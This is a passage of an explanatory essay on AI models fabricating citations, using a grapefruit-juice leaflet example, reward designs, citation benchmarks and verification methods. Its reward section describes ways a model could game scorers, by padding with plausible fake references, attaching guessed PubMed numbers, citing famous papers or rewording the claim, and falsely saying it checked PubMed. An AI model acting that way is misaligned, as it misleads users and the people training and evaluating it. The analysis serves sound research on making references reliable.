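The assistant can also give both the lead and directions for a search. Users who check the lead and find it false can still search, so the combination is worth 4.1 to them, assuming the search works as well as before. A user who pastes in the lead unchecked never searches and loses 18 on average. With these numbers, adding the lead to the directions helps only if at least 95 per cent of users check. The lead would be worth more if the search were harder. A clinical trial is easy to find on PubMed, but a half-remembered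 chapter in an out-of-print book may be the only starting point for research on its subject.

### Leaving out the doubtful details

So far the lead has been a complete reference with a 30 per cent chance of being right. Suppose the assistant leaves out the authors and exact title and gives only the kind of trial, the journal and the approximate year. Fewer details can be wrong, so the chance that everything it says is right might rise to 70 per cent. The value becomes 6 − 8u, and the lead breaks even when 75 per cent of users don't check, up from 10 per cent.

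A shorter lead takes longer to check because the user has no title to search for. Doubling the penalty for checking to 2 moves the break-even point only slightly, to about 71 per cent. Leaving out the details should also reduce u, because no editor will accept "a small trial in *Clinical Pharmacology & Therapeutics* around 2000" as a reference, so the user has to find the paper to complete it.

An assistant can leave out too much detail. "There has been research on grapefruit juice and simvastatin" is almost certainly true but nearly useless, because V shrinks along with the detail. A detail belongs in the lead if it shortens the search enough to make up for the times it is wrong. The journal's name easily qualifies, as does an author's surname if the assistant is fairly sure of it, but a guessed PubMed number does not.

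### Four rewards for the same request

What a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on how its answers are scored. There are four possible rewards here. The first counts well-formed references. The second grades answers right or wrong against an answer key, which here contains the 2000 trial. The third gives a point if the identifier leads to a real record. The fourth gives a point if the work exists, the reference is correct and the work supports the user's claim. It gives zero points for declining and deducts 3 points for an error.

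| Reply | Well-formed | Right or wrong | Identifier resolves | Exists and supports, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Marchetti paper | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2000 trial with a guessed PubMed number | 1 | 0 | probably 1 | −3 |
| 2004 paper, correctly cited, with its number | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2000 trial, correct in every detail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unverified lead | 0 | 0 | 0 | depends on the scorer |
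| Refusal or search strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rewards never go below zero, so whatever they count as a success, a model can't score lower by attempting an answer than by refusing.

If a reward counts well-formed references, the Marchetti paper earns as much as the real trial, and ten such papers earn ten times as much. A hurried human rater who likes to see sources may apply this reward without noticing. Naboulsi built a simple scorer that rates answers only on how many references they have and how plausible the references' format, authors and journals look. It scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's answer to the same question 86 per cent of the time. Almost all of that preference came from the number of references, and answers with the same number usually tied. A scorer like this would favour a model that cites more, whether or not the works exist,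 but the experiment doesn't show that any developer uses one.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built an even cruder reward for legal questions, adding up citations, legal jargon and length. They point out that this reward doesn't penalise a model for never answering the question, and the model they trained mostly stopped giving usable answers while citing far more. Stricter rules about form would not have helped, because every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers passed a check for plausible structure, which does not test whether the case exists.

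Under right-or-wrong grading, the Marchetti paper earns nothing, but neither does a refusal. A guess at the full citation for the 2000 trial earns 0.3 on average, so a model maximizing its reward should always guess. The unverified lead also earns nothing, because it lacks the title that the answer key requires, so the model would learn to fill in details it should leave out. When several papers would do, a good source missing from the key is marked wrong. A language model can grade without a key, but Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept incorrect answers, especially long ones.

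Rewarding the model when an identifier resolves is a weak safeguard, even though it relies on an outside database, because the model could attach almost any plausible PubMed number to the Marchetti reference and collect the point. A better check compares the record's title and authors with the reference, which catches both that and the guessed number on the real trial. The model can still pass by citing a famous paper whose details it has memorized, such as Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, even in a leaflet about grapefruit juice. The 2004 paper would be a more plausible and more dangerous choice because it concerns the right drug and the right juice but can't show when the effect ends.

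A search tool can also guarantee that a cited paper exists. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a model that must choose its answer from papers it has retrieved from the Semantic Scholar database. The model is rewarded for picking the paper that a published author cited at that point in the text. This is a reasonable stand-in for checking that the paper supports the claim, but authors sometimes cite papers that don't support their claims, and another paper may have supported the claim just as well.

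**Checking existence and support, with a penalty,** is the only one of the four under which inventing a reference is worse than admitting ignorance. At p = 0.3, writing out the full reference earns −1.8 on average, so the model should decline. The check must be strict because errors it misses go unpenalised, and the penalty is necessary because without it every guess is still worth trying.

Some loopholes remain:

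- Support is hard to judge. A scorer that reads only abstracts, or looks for matching topics, may pass the 2004 paper.
- The model can change the claim. It might rewrite the leaflet's sentence as "grapefruit juice raises simvastatin levels", which dozens of papers support, and cite one of those. The scorer has to compare the source with the sentence the user wanted to support.
- The reward covers the reference but not what the assistant says about its own work. If a remembered reference happens to be right, "I've confirmed this on PubMed" costs nothing even when it is false.
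- A bare refusal and a good search strategy both earn zero, so nothing encourages the model to give directions.

A small bonus for useful directions would fix the last problem but make the model more cautious. With a bonus of b, the expected score of a full reference must exceed b instead of zero, so the confidence threshold becomes (k + b) / (1 + k). For a penalty of 3 and a bonus of 0.2, it rises from 0.75 to 0.8. Too large a bonus would teach the model to send users to search for papers it knows well.

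*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives expressing uncertainty the same full point as a right answer. Under that rule, declining is at least as good as answering at any value of p. The trained model still answered many questions, which the paper attributes to training that began with a capable model and changed its behavior as little as possible. A model that maximized this reward could refuse everything, which would leave the leaflet writer with nothing.

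### What the arithmetic assumes

All of these thresholds require the model to have a usable estimate of p, which calibration alone doesn't provide. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. If its figure for references were always 30 per cent, a penalty of 3 would make it decline every request, including requests for papers it remembers well. In a simulation with more realistic confidence scores, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the right answers. A strict threshold can therefore withhold many good leads from users. How many depends on how well real models can separate real references from invented ones.

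The value of a lead also differs between users, so an average may not fit any of them. Suppose half of all users always check and the other half never do. At p = 0.3 the lead is worth 2 to each user who checks and −18 to each who doesn't. Withholding it from everyone is better than giving it to everyone, but it deprives the users who check of a useful lead. An assistant can do better by considering what a user has said, such as a promise to look up every lead. H is harder to judge, because patients harmed by a false reference in a leaflet never spoke to the assistant.

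Finally, a reference contains several answers. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure of the journal, 80 per cent sure of the approximate year, 40 per cent sure of the title and 35 per cent sure of the authors, and has almost no chance of getting the PubMed number right. If the scorer marks the whole reply wrong for any error, even a lead with only the journal and year has about a 70 per cent chance of being right, just short of the 75 per cent threshold. If the scorer marks each detail separately, again with a penalty of 3, the journal and year together earn 0.8 points on average, while the title, authors and number lose about 6. With separate marking, the best reply is therefore the unverified lead, which gives only the journal and approximate year.

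Scoring each detail separately can also miss a false citation, because the details can all be real but come from different papers. If a model joined the title of the 2004 paper to the journal of the 2000 trial, a scorer who checked each against a list would pass both. The scorer has to check that all the details belong to one paper, and that this paper supports the claim.

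## Tests that ask models for references

The thresholds and scores above depend on the probability that a remembered reference is right, which so far has been a made-up number. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for biomedical papers. The researchers took 69 passages from published papers in ten areas, including pharmacology, and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They then asked 26 models from eight developers, without search tools, to supply the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and a PubMed number or DOI. Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt produced 24,518 responses that the researchers could classify.

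### What the models put in the gap

The researchers searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Their results divide up as follows:

| Response | Share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Fabricated: no paper found with that title | 55.4% |
| Real title, but no identifier that leads to the paper | 12.0% |
| Real title and working identifier, but a fault in the journal, year or authors | 16.0% |
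| Correct in every field | 14.9% |
| Declined | 1.7% |

More than half of the responses named a paper that the searches could not find. Another 28 per cent named a real paper but got something else wrong, and only about one in seven was right throughout. The share a writer could use unchanged may be even smaller, because Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages.

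The averages include some old and some very small models. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated 98.4 per cent of its responses and never gave a real title with a working identifier. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 per cent of their responses and got every field right in 31.8 per cent. That is a clear improvement, though it may come partly from more recent training data. The newest model in the test came out in May 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest current models.

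The passages may also have been harder than an ordinary request. In 50 of the 69, the reference that the researchers removed was a fabrication they had already identified in the published literature. The other 19 had real references. A sentence that an author supported with a nonexistent paper may have no good source, and declining may be the best answer. The headline rates combine both kinds of passage, so they don't show how much easier the 19 were.

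These 50 passages did let the researchers test whether models repeat fake references that are already in print, and the models rarely did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between a model's title and the printed fake was 0.34, and the identifiers almost never matched. A blacklist of known fake references would therefore catch few of the new ones.

### The right paper with the wrong authors

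Models got some details of a reference wrong more often than others. When a model gave a real title and an identifier that led to the paper, the journal was correct 97.1 per cent of the time and the year 95.8 per cent, but the list of authors only 51.7 per cent. Usually the model got the first author right and invented the others. Chen and colleagues also found, in computer science, that author lists were the least accurate part of the references from every model they tested.

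Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have scored about the same on a test that only checked whether the papers exist, because they gave a real title with a working identifier in 77.6 and 76.6 per cent of responses. But Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7 per cent of those references and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7 per cent. As a result, 54.6 per cent of all responses from Opus 4.6 were correct in every field, the best result of any model tested, compared with 19.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

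Models could have avoided many of these errors without a better memory. Topaz and colleagues accepted "et al." in place of the remaining authors, so a model that knew the first author could have given that name and "et al." without penalty. But their prompt asked for the complete reference, which probably encouraged models to fill in every name.

This pattern supports the unverified lead, which keeps the journal and approximate date and leaves out the coauthors. But the 97 per cent applies only to papers that the model had identified correctly, and an assistant doesn't know in advance which ones those are. When the title was real but no identifier led to the paper, the journal was correct in 67.7 per cent of cases and the year in 65.0 per cent. The fabricated titles have no real record to compare against, so nobody can say how often the journal and year would have helped a user find something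 suitable.

Real models have also made errors like the guessed PubMed number in the grapefruit example. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Another gave the correct title of a paper on immunotherapy with the identifier of an economics paper.

### The model that declined half the time

Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1 per cent of its responses, stating that it could not supply reliable details. It fabricated references in 10.2 per cent of all its responses, the lowest share of any model, and in 21.3 per cent of those where it gave an answer. The lower figure shows how often a request to this model ends in a fake reference, but a user who has just received a reference needs the higher one, because it leaves out the requests the model declined.

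Declining is rare among the other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9 per cent of the time. The remaining 24 each declined in fewer than 3 per cent of responses, and most never did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of those 24, answered nearly everything and fabricated 13.0 per cent of its responses. So when Opus 4.8 did answer, it was more likely to fabricate than Sonnet 4.5.

That is surprising if Opus 4.8 declined the requests it was least likely to get right. It may still have done so, since the two models know different things. To find out, the researchers would have to make Opus 4.8 answer the requests it declined and count the fabricated answers. Kalai and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-5-mini, whose accuracy roughly doubled when it was free to decline, but they asked for facts, not references.

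Which of the two models did better depends on what counts as a mistake. If a grader gives 1 point for naming a real paper, deducts 3 for a fabricated one and gives nothing for declining, Sonnet 4.5 averages at least 0.45 points per response and Opus 4.8 only 0.07. If the grader instead requires every field to be correct, Sonnet 4.5 averages −2.1 or worse, while Opus 4.8 averages no worse than −1.4, even if every reference it gave had a mistake. The lenient rule suits a user who will look up the paper and copy the details from its record, and the strict one suits a user who will paste the reference into the leaflet.

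The count of refusals also doesn't separate bare refusals from those followed by good search directions, so the 52.1 per cent could describe either a very useful model or a rather useless one.

### Prompts that forbid an honest "no"

Some tests leave a model no acceptable way to decline. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for papers in 40 fields of computer science. The prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a machine-readable format, with no empty lists, no explanations and "no apologies". If a model refused in ordinary words anyway, *GhostCite* counted the reply as a format error and excluded it from the calculation.

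Of the 331,809 references that the researchers extracted, 50.3 per cent had a title that did not match any real work closely enough. The rate ranged from 14.2 per cent for a DeepSeek model to 94.9 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 50.9 per cent. The prompt asked for "realistic and credible references", which may have contributed to these rates, since a fabricated reference can also be realistic.

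A test like this shows how much a model can recall when it has to fill every place on a list, and it allows a fair comparison between models under the same demand. It can't show how often a model would decline if allowed to, or whether it would warn that a reference was doubtful. Xu and colleagues treat their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate for everyday use. The results are more relevant to software that calls a model automatically and requires a fixed format. A developer who writes "return exactly ten references" into such a program creates much the same conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

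The average rate of invalid references also varied by subject: it was 28.8 per cent for research on language processing and 80.2 per cent for research on digital libraries. DeepSeek's model, the most reliable overall, ranged from 2.6 per cent in computer vision to 52.5 per cent in a category of miscellaneous topics. A user who has had good results in one field therefore has little reason to expect them in another.

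### Narrow requests and recent papers

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) varied the request. They gave four models 144 questions from science, medicine, the humanities and other fields, and asked for a short academic paragraph with a list of references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had already reported high rates of nonexistent references from ChatGPT, but Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier work often used only one kind of prompt.

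When the researchers simply asked for five references, 38.1 per cent of Claude Sonnet's closely matched an existing work, as did 23.5 per cent of GPT-4o's. When they also required publication dates within a set period, usually about five years long and always ending in 2025, Claude Sonnet's share fell to 11.9 per cent and GPT-4o's to 1.9 per cent. The models nearly always gave a date inside that period, so checking only the dates would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

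Xu and colleagues also found that references with recent dates were more often invalid, with the rate rising from 27.6 per cent for those dated 2000 to 98.8 per cent for those dated 2025. The models supplied these dates themselves, so they may just tend to put recent dates on papers they invent. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the researchers set the dates and the share of papers that existed still dropped for recent dates. Models probably do worse on recent papers because these have had little time to be mentioned elsewhere and may have come out after a model's training ended.

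The leaflet writer can use a trial from 2000. If the editor accepted only sources from the last five years, the assistant should be much less willing to name one from memory, and search directions would be more useful.

Longer lists are not always worse. In another version of the prompt, Zhao and colleagues asked for a survey of several approaches to a question, with eight references. Claude Sonnet improved to 47.5 per cent, while Qwen 2.5 14B, a much smaller model, fell from 9.0 to 2.0 per cent. A model can fill a broad survey with any relevant papers it can cite correctly, which helps only if there are enough of them. The leaflet writer's request is narrow, since very few papers measured the effect of the juice a week later.

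Another version told the models not to claim access to documents memorized in training. The models still supplied references, but left out the DOI more often. Anthropic asks Claude to omit identifiers it doesn't know, so this was an improvement in one respect. The scores could not reflect that improvement, because a reference without a DOI is harder to match with a record. Some references moved from "existing" to "unresolved", the class for references that the researchers' program could neither confirm nor rule out.

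*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compares 36 academic-style documents generated by four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, under stricter and looser citation requirements. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. When prompts were unconstrained, the more common problem was unsupported claims in the text. The sample is small, but the trade-off is plausible. An assistant that stops supplying references may only be replacing false references with false general statements, which are harder to spot because there is no title to search for.

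All these prompts state their demands at the start, whereas the leaflet writer insisted after the assistant had said that it couldn't look anything up. The model might then be less likely to invent a reference, because doing so would contradict what it had just told the user, or more likely, because of the pressure. Topaz and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues describe no test in which the user repeats the demand after a refusal, so their rates don't show which happens.

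### One reference, three verdicts

It is tempting to average these results into a single rate of fake references. The tests differ too much for that, and the grapefruit trial shows why. This is how each would classify three possible replies:

| Reply | Topaz and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2000 trial, correct except for a guessed PubMed number | Partial match | Valid | Existing |
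| The 2000 trial, correct except that all the authors are wrong | Verifiable, but not correct in every field | Valid | Unresolved |
| "I can't give you a reliable source" | Declined | Format error, left out of the rate | No reference to count |

Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so neither mistake affects their result. Zhao and colleagues calculate a score in which the title counts for 60 per cent, the authors for 20, the year for 15 and the journal for 5. They classify a reference as an existing work if it scores at least 0.85 and as fabricated if it scores below 0.60. A reference that is correct except for its authors scores 0.80, which falls between the two thresholds. In nearly every combination of model and prompt, between 36 and 61 per cent of references fell into this middle class. The researchers checked 35 of them by hand and found that 16 were fabricated.

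The strictness of the title match also affects how many references are counted as invented. Topaz and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both require a similarity of about 90 per cent, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title. A model that rewords a real paper's title more than this will appear to have invented the paper. None of the three classifications has a category for an unverified lead, which has no title by design.

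The tests also count different things. Topaz and colleagues count responses, each of which should contain one reference. The other two tests count references, so a reply with thirty invented references counts thirty times as much as a reply with one.

Two of the tests included DeepSeek-V3.1, with very different results. In computer science, 85.8 per cent of its references passed the title check. In biomedicine, only 45.4 per cent of its responses gave a real title with a working identifier. Part of the gap comes from the stricter check in biomedicine, since an identifier can be wrong when the title is right. The tasks also differed: Xu and colleagues asked for papers related to an example in a broad field, which allowed a model to name famous ones, while each biomedical passage needed a source for one particular statement. The biomedical task is closer to what the leaflet writer wants, so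 the lower figure is probably the better guide for such a request.

### Guessing at questions of fact

More recent figures exist for factual questions than for references. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its *AA-Omniscience* test with 6,000 questions in six areas, including law and health. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

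The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The number of correct answers has no direct effect on it.

The leading models differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the setting that lets it reason longest, even though only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets more of the questions right. A model that knows a lot can evidently still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

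Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent wrongly. It gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 10 per cent. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22 out of 32, or about 69 per cent, though it was wrong on only about a quarter of the questions it tried to answer.

The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, from its net score of 54 and its rate of 11 per cent, gives about 59 per cent right, 5 per cent wrong and 36 per cent partial or declined. Fable 5.1 gets more answers right, 68 per cent to 59, but it guesses far more often, so it trails by 46 to 54 under the test's own penalty for wrong answers. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, which may be closer to the harm of a false source in a patient leaflet, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

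These rates are only indirect evidence of how models handle references, so they can't replace a direct test. A model could be good at declining questions about dates and laws and still invent a list of authors, because references normally include one. A model may also be more careful with references than with other facts if its developer trained it to be.

Rates are also hard to compare over time if the test changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's models then got worse, because the test changed in between. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that it had removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others.

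OpenAI's own figures for the same models are very different from these. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and, a few hours later, 2 per cent. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI may well have used different questions, but a different denominator alone can produce a gap of this size. If a model answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly at the other two, its hallucination rate is 2 per cent of all questions but 100 per cent by the definition in AA-Omniscience.

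## Whether checking helps: the model's own confidence and outside lookup

Unless an assistant refuses every request for a source, it has to tell remembered papers from invented ones. Offering a reference as an unverified lead requires the finest distinctions, because the assistant must judge each detail separately. Some evidence comes from how consistently the model answers and from what happens inside the network as it answers, neither of which requires a search tool. The rest comes from looking the reference up. Both kinds of evidence can be wrong, though usually about different references.

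### Asking who wrote the paper

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, started from the idea that a model that can cite a paper should be able to name its authors. They asked each of six models for five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and checked whether each title was real by searching the web for the exact wording. They then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways.

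The researchers asked the model a direct question, whether the paper exists, ten times and recorded the share of "yes" answers. They also asked an indirect question, who the authors are, in three separate conversations so that no answer could influence the next, and had the model estimate how far the lists of names overlapped. The method comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses who saw nothing might both agree that the suspect held a gun, but they are unlikely to invent the same detailed description of it.

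For GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, the best direct question scored 0.887 and the indirect one 0.878. The score is the probability that the check rates a random real title above a random invented one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect check would score 1. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two kinds worked best for every model. Neither kind of question was much use on its own with the smallest Llama 2 model.

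When asked directly whether a title exists, a model tends to accept one that merely sounds likely, such as "A survey on" followed by the topic. The indirect question fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three conversations, named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

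An invented title about simvastatin and grapefruit juice could pass the check in the same way. Some researchers worked on both the 2000 trial and the 2004 paper, so a model might name them every time for any title on the subject. The check can also reject a real paper if the model knows the title but never learned who wrote it.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model may contain enough information to recognize many of the references it invents, but not use it while writing. They say their checks are only partly reliable and use too many resources to be practical, and that someone who only wants to detect fake references should consult a publication index instead. Kalai and colleagues later used a version of the same principle when they had models answer each factual question twice and decline if the answers disagreed.

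### Repetition and agreement between models

An easier check is to ask for references several times and keep the ones that recur. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested this with ten models and 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Each model answered every prompt three times, and software searched for the resulting references in three databases.

Of the references that a model gave in only one of the three runs, 28.6 per cent matched a real work. Of those that it gave at least twice, 88.9 per cent did. Agreement between models was an even stronger sign:

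| Models that named the title | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second model. This is probably because models that have learned about a real paper from the same published record tend to give the same title, while the titles they invent can vary widely.

These percentages may be too favorable. In part of the experiment, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers to choose from. The totals evidently include those answers, because the overall rate of unmatched references, about 42 per cent, is lower than the rate for either kind of prompt that relied on memory (55 and 74 per cent). If the agreement figures include them too, some of the agreement only shows that several models copied from the same list.

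The filters also favor famous papers. The real papers that the models named had typically been cited hundreds of times, and for some models more than a thousand, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. A real paper on a small drug trial might appear in only one run out of three, and the repetition filter would discard it. The answers of three models are also not always independent. Of all the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano named, 54 per cent came from both, while most other pairs shared between 15 and 25 per cent. Naser left out the largest models of the time and those specialized in reasoning, so the percentages may differ for the best current models.

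Repeating the question is still a useful test for someone without access to a database. The leaflet writer could ask it in three new conversations, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. If the same title comes back, it is worth searching for first. But agreement between the answers doesn't show that the paper supports the sentence about the seventh day.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

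Consistency checks use only a model's answers. Other researchers have looked inside models for signs that they lack the information they need. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied two small versions of Google's Gemma 2, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

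A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate those numbers into simpler patterns, and found one that was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The pattern for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film title *20 Angry Men*, but not on "Michael Jordan" or *12 Angry Men*.

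The researchers then changed the patterns to see whether this affected what the model wrote. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions, and it even declined one about a famous basketball player. When they removed the pattern, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in larger models.

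The patterns were present after pretraining, before anyone had trained the model to decline, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that later training uses a signal the model already has. They also found that the "unknown" pattern interferes with recall. Later parts of the network normally attend to the name to retrieve facts about it, and the pattern weakens that attention.

Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline to answer by default. An unfamiliar name reinforces the model's "can't answer" signals, while a familiar one activates "known answer" signals that suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signals for the invented name Michael Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

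In the earlier example, where the model wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy, his name had weakly activated the "known" signals. When the researchers suppressed those signals strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. But their changes had to be much larger than the signals' normal strength, and activating the "unfamiliar name" signals was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

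These signals track familiarity, not whether the model has stored a particular paper, so they should work best on obscure subjects, where almost nothing would be familiar to the model, and worst on popular ones.

### No single signal for a fake reference

Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the internal state of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, as it processed each part of a reference it had written. Separate probes predicted errors in the author list, title, journal or conference, year and DOI. They scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the same scale as before.

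But a probe trained on one detail was nearly useless on the others, scoring 0.46 to 0.59. A model may therefore have a reliable internal sign of a wrong author but no corresponding sign of a wrong year, at least not in the same place. The researchers also found small groups of neurons associated with errors in particular details. Amplifying those neurons increased errors and suppressing them reduced errors, while switching off randomly chosen neurons did not help.

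Judging each detail separately fits the unverified lead better than making a single yes-or-no decision about the whole reference. A developer could in principle use five probes to delete the details that look doubtful and keep the rest. But the probes measure the model's internal state over the words of each detail, so the software would have to let the model write a guess and then remove it before the user saw it. An outsider can't do this with a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

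It is also unclear what the probes detect. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors that read a model's internal state, reports that a flaw in how one widely used test was built lets detectors succeed by responding to wording. References could have the same problem. Naser trained a classifier only on features of the visible text of references, such as title length and number of authors, and it scored 0.876. Invented references had fewer authors on average and used "et al." 5 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for real ones. A probe may therefore succeed partly by detecting short author lists rather than any internal trace of doubt. The two scores come from different models and references, so they can't settle the question. A fair test would compare a probe with a text-only classifier on the same data.

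### What search leaves unfixed

An assistant with a search tool doesn't have to rely on its own confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how well GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, could write references to 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave the models each paper's title and first author and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a text format many scientists use for bibliographies. They then checked nine details of each entry, including the title, authors, DOI and page numbers, against published records.

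The models got 83.6 per cent of the details right, but only 50.9 per cent of the entries were right throughout. Fame made a large difference:

| Papers | Details correct | Page numbers correct | DOI correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| Published in 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% | 52.2% |

If the models had simply copied what they found, fame should have mattered much less, so the researchers infer that the models still depend heavily on memory. Some of the gap could also come from search engines that had not yet indexed the newest papers well. Consulting more sources did not guarantee better results. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources per paper and got 81.4 per cent of details right, while Gemini consulted eight and got 88.9 per cent right.

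Most of the errors were harmless compared with those in closed-book tests. Models left out 10.1 per cent of the details, invented 1.8 per cent and took 1.0 per cent from a different work. The other errors were partial matches, often in the formatting of a title. However, an author list counted as correct if the first author's surname matched. Requiring every surname would have lowered accuracy for authors from about 91 to 80 per cent.

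This task was also easier than the leaflet writer's, because the request already contained the title of a real paper. These results don't show how often the models would have found a suitable paper for a claim, or refused to supply one when none existed.

### Letting software copy the record

The obvious remedy is to take the details from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that retrieves a paper's published record, and tested it in two arrangements. In the first, the model could call the tool while searching. In the second, the model wrote its entry as before, then received the database record with instructions to correct the entry. The second arrangement worked better, raising the share of completely correct entries from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent and introducing errors into only 0.8 per cent of the correct details. The first arrangement, which the researchers could test on only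 two of the models, introduced errors into 4.8 per cent of them.

The 78.3 per cent is probably higher than a user would get. In the second arrangement, the software looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the researchers' own list, so the model did not have to find the right paper. The researchers had also used the same software to assemble much of the answer key.

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* goes further and keeps the model from handling the citation details. The model searches DBLP, a database of computer science papers, and chooses a record. Software fetches that record, writes it directly to a file, and gives the model only the file's location, so the model has no chance to alter a name or page number.

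The test used 104 deliberately vague descriptions of real papers, such as one that gave only an author's surname, a subject and a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through them in three ways, and the experiment ran three times:

| Result | Web search only | Database, model writes the entry | Database, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, every detail correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
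| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Some of the wrong details were plausible. With only web search, the model changed the first name of the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal". Both setups that used the database eliminated such errors, so the main advantage of copying entries directly here was that nothing went missing. The answer key also came from DBLP, so it favors entries copied from there.

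Direct copying did not reduce the rate of wrong papers, which stayed at about 15 per cent however the model used the database. Sometimes the description fitted several papers, and the test did not let the model ask which one the user meant, as it could in ordinary use. When the model chooses the wrong paper, the user gets a reference with a real title, real authors, a working DOI and no visible mistake. If an assistant wrongly picked the 2004 paper for the leaflet, for example, software would still copy its PubMed record perfectly.

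### A real source that doesn't support the claim

Looking up a paper's record shows whether the paper exists and whether the reference describes it correctly. A person or an AI system has to read the paper to determine whether it supports a claim.

Some products help with this by pointing to passages. Anthropic (2025) offers developers a Citations feature, which divides a supplied document into sentences and lets Claude attach the relevant ones to each statement in its answer. Developers don't pay for the quoted words as output, which suggests that software, rather than the model, inserts them from the document. If so, this is the same principle as copying a database record. One customer, a financial software company called Endex, reports that problems with invented sources and formatting fell from 10 per cent to zero. This testimonial appears in a product announcement, so it is weak evidence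 of how the feature performs elsewhere.

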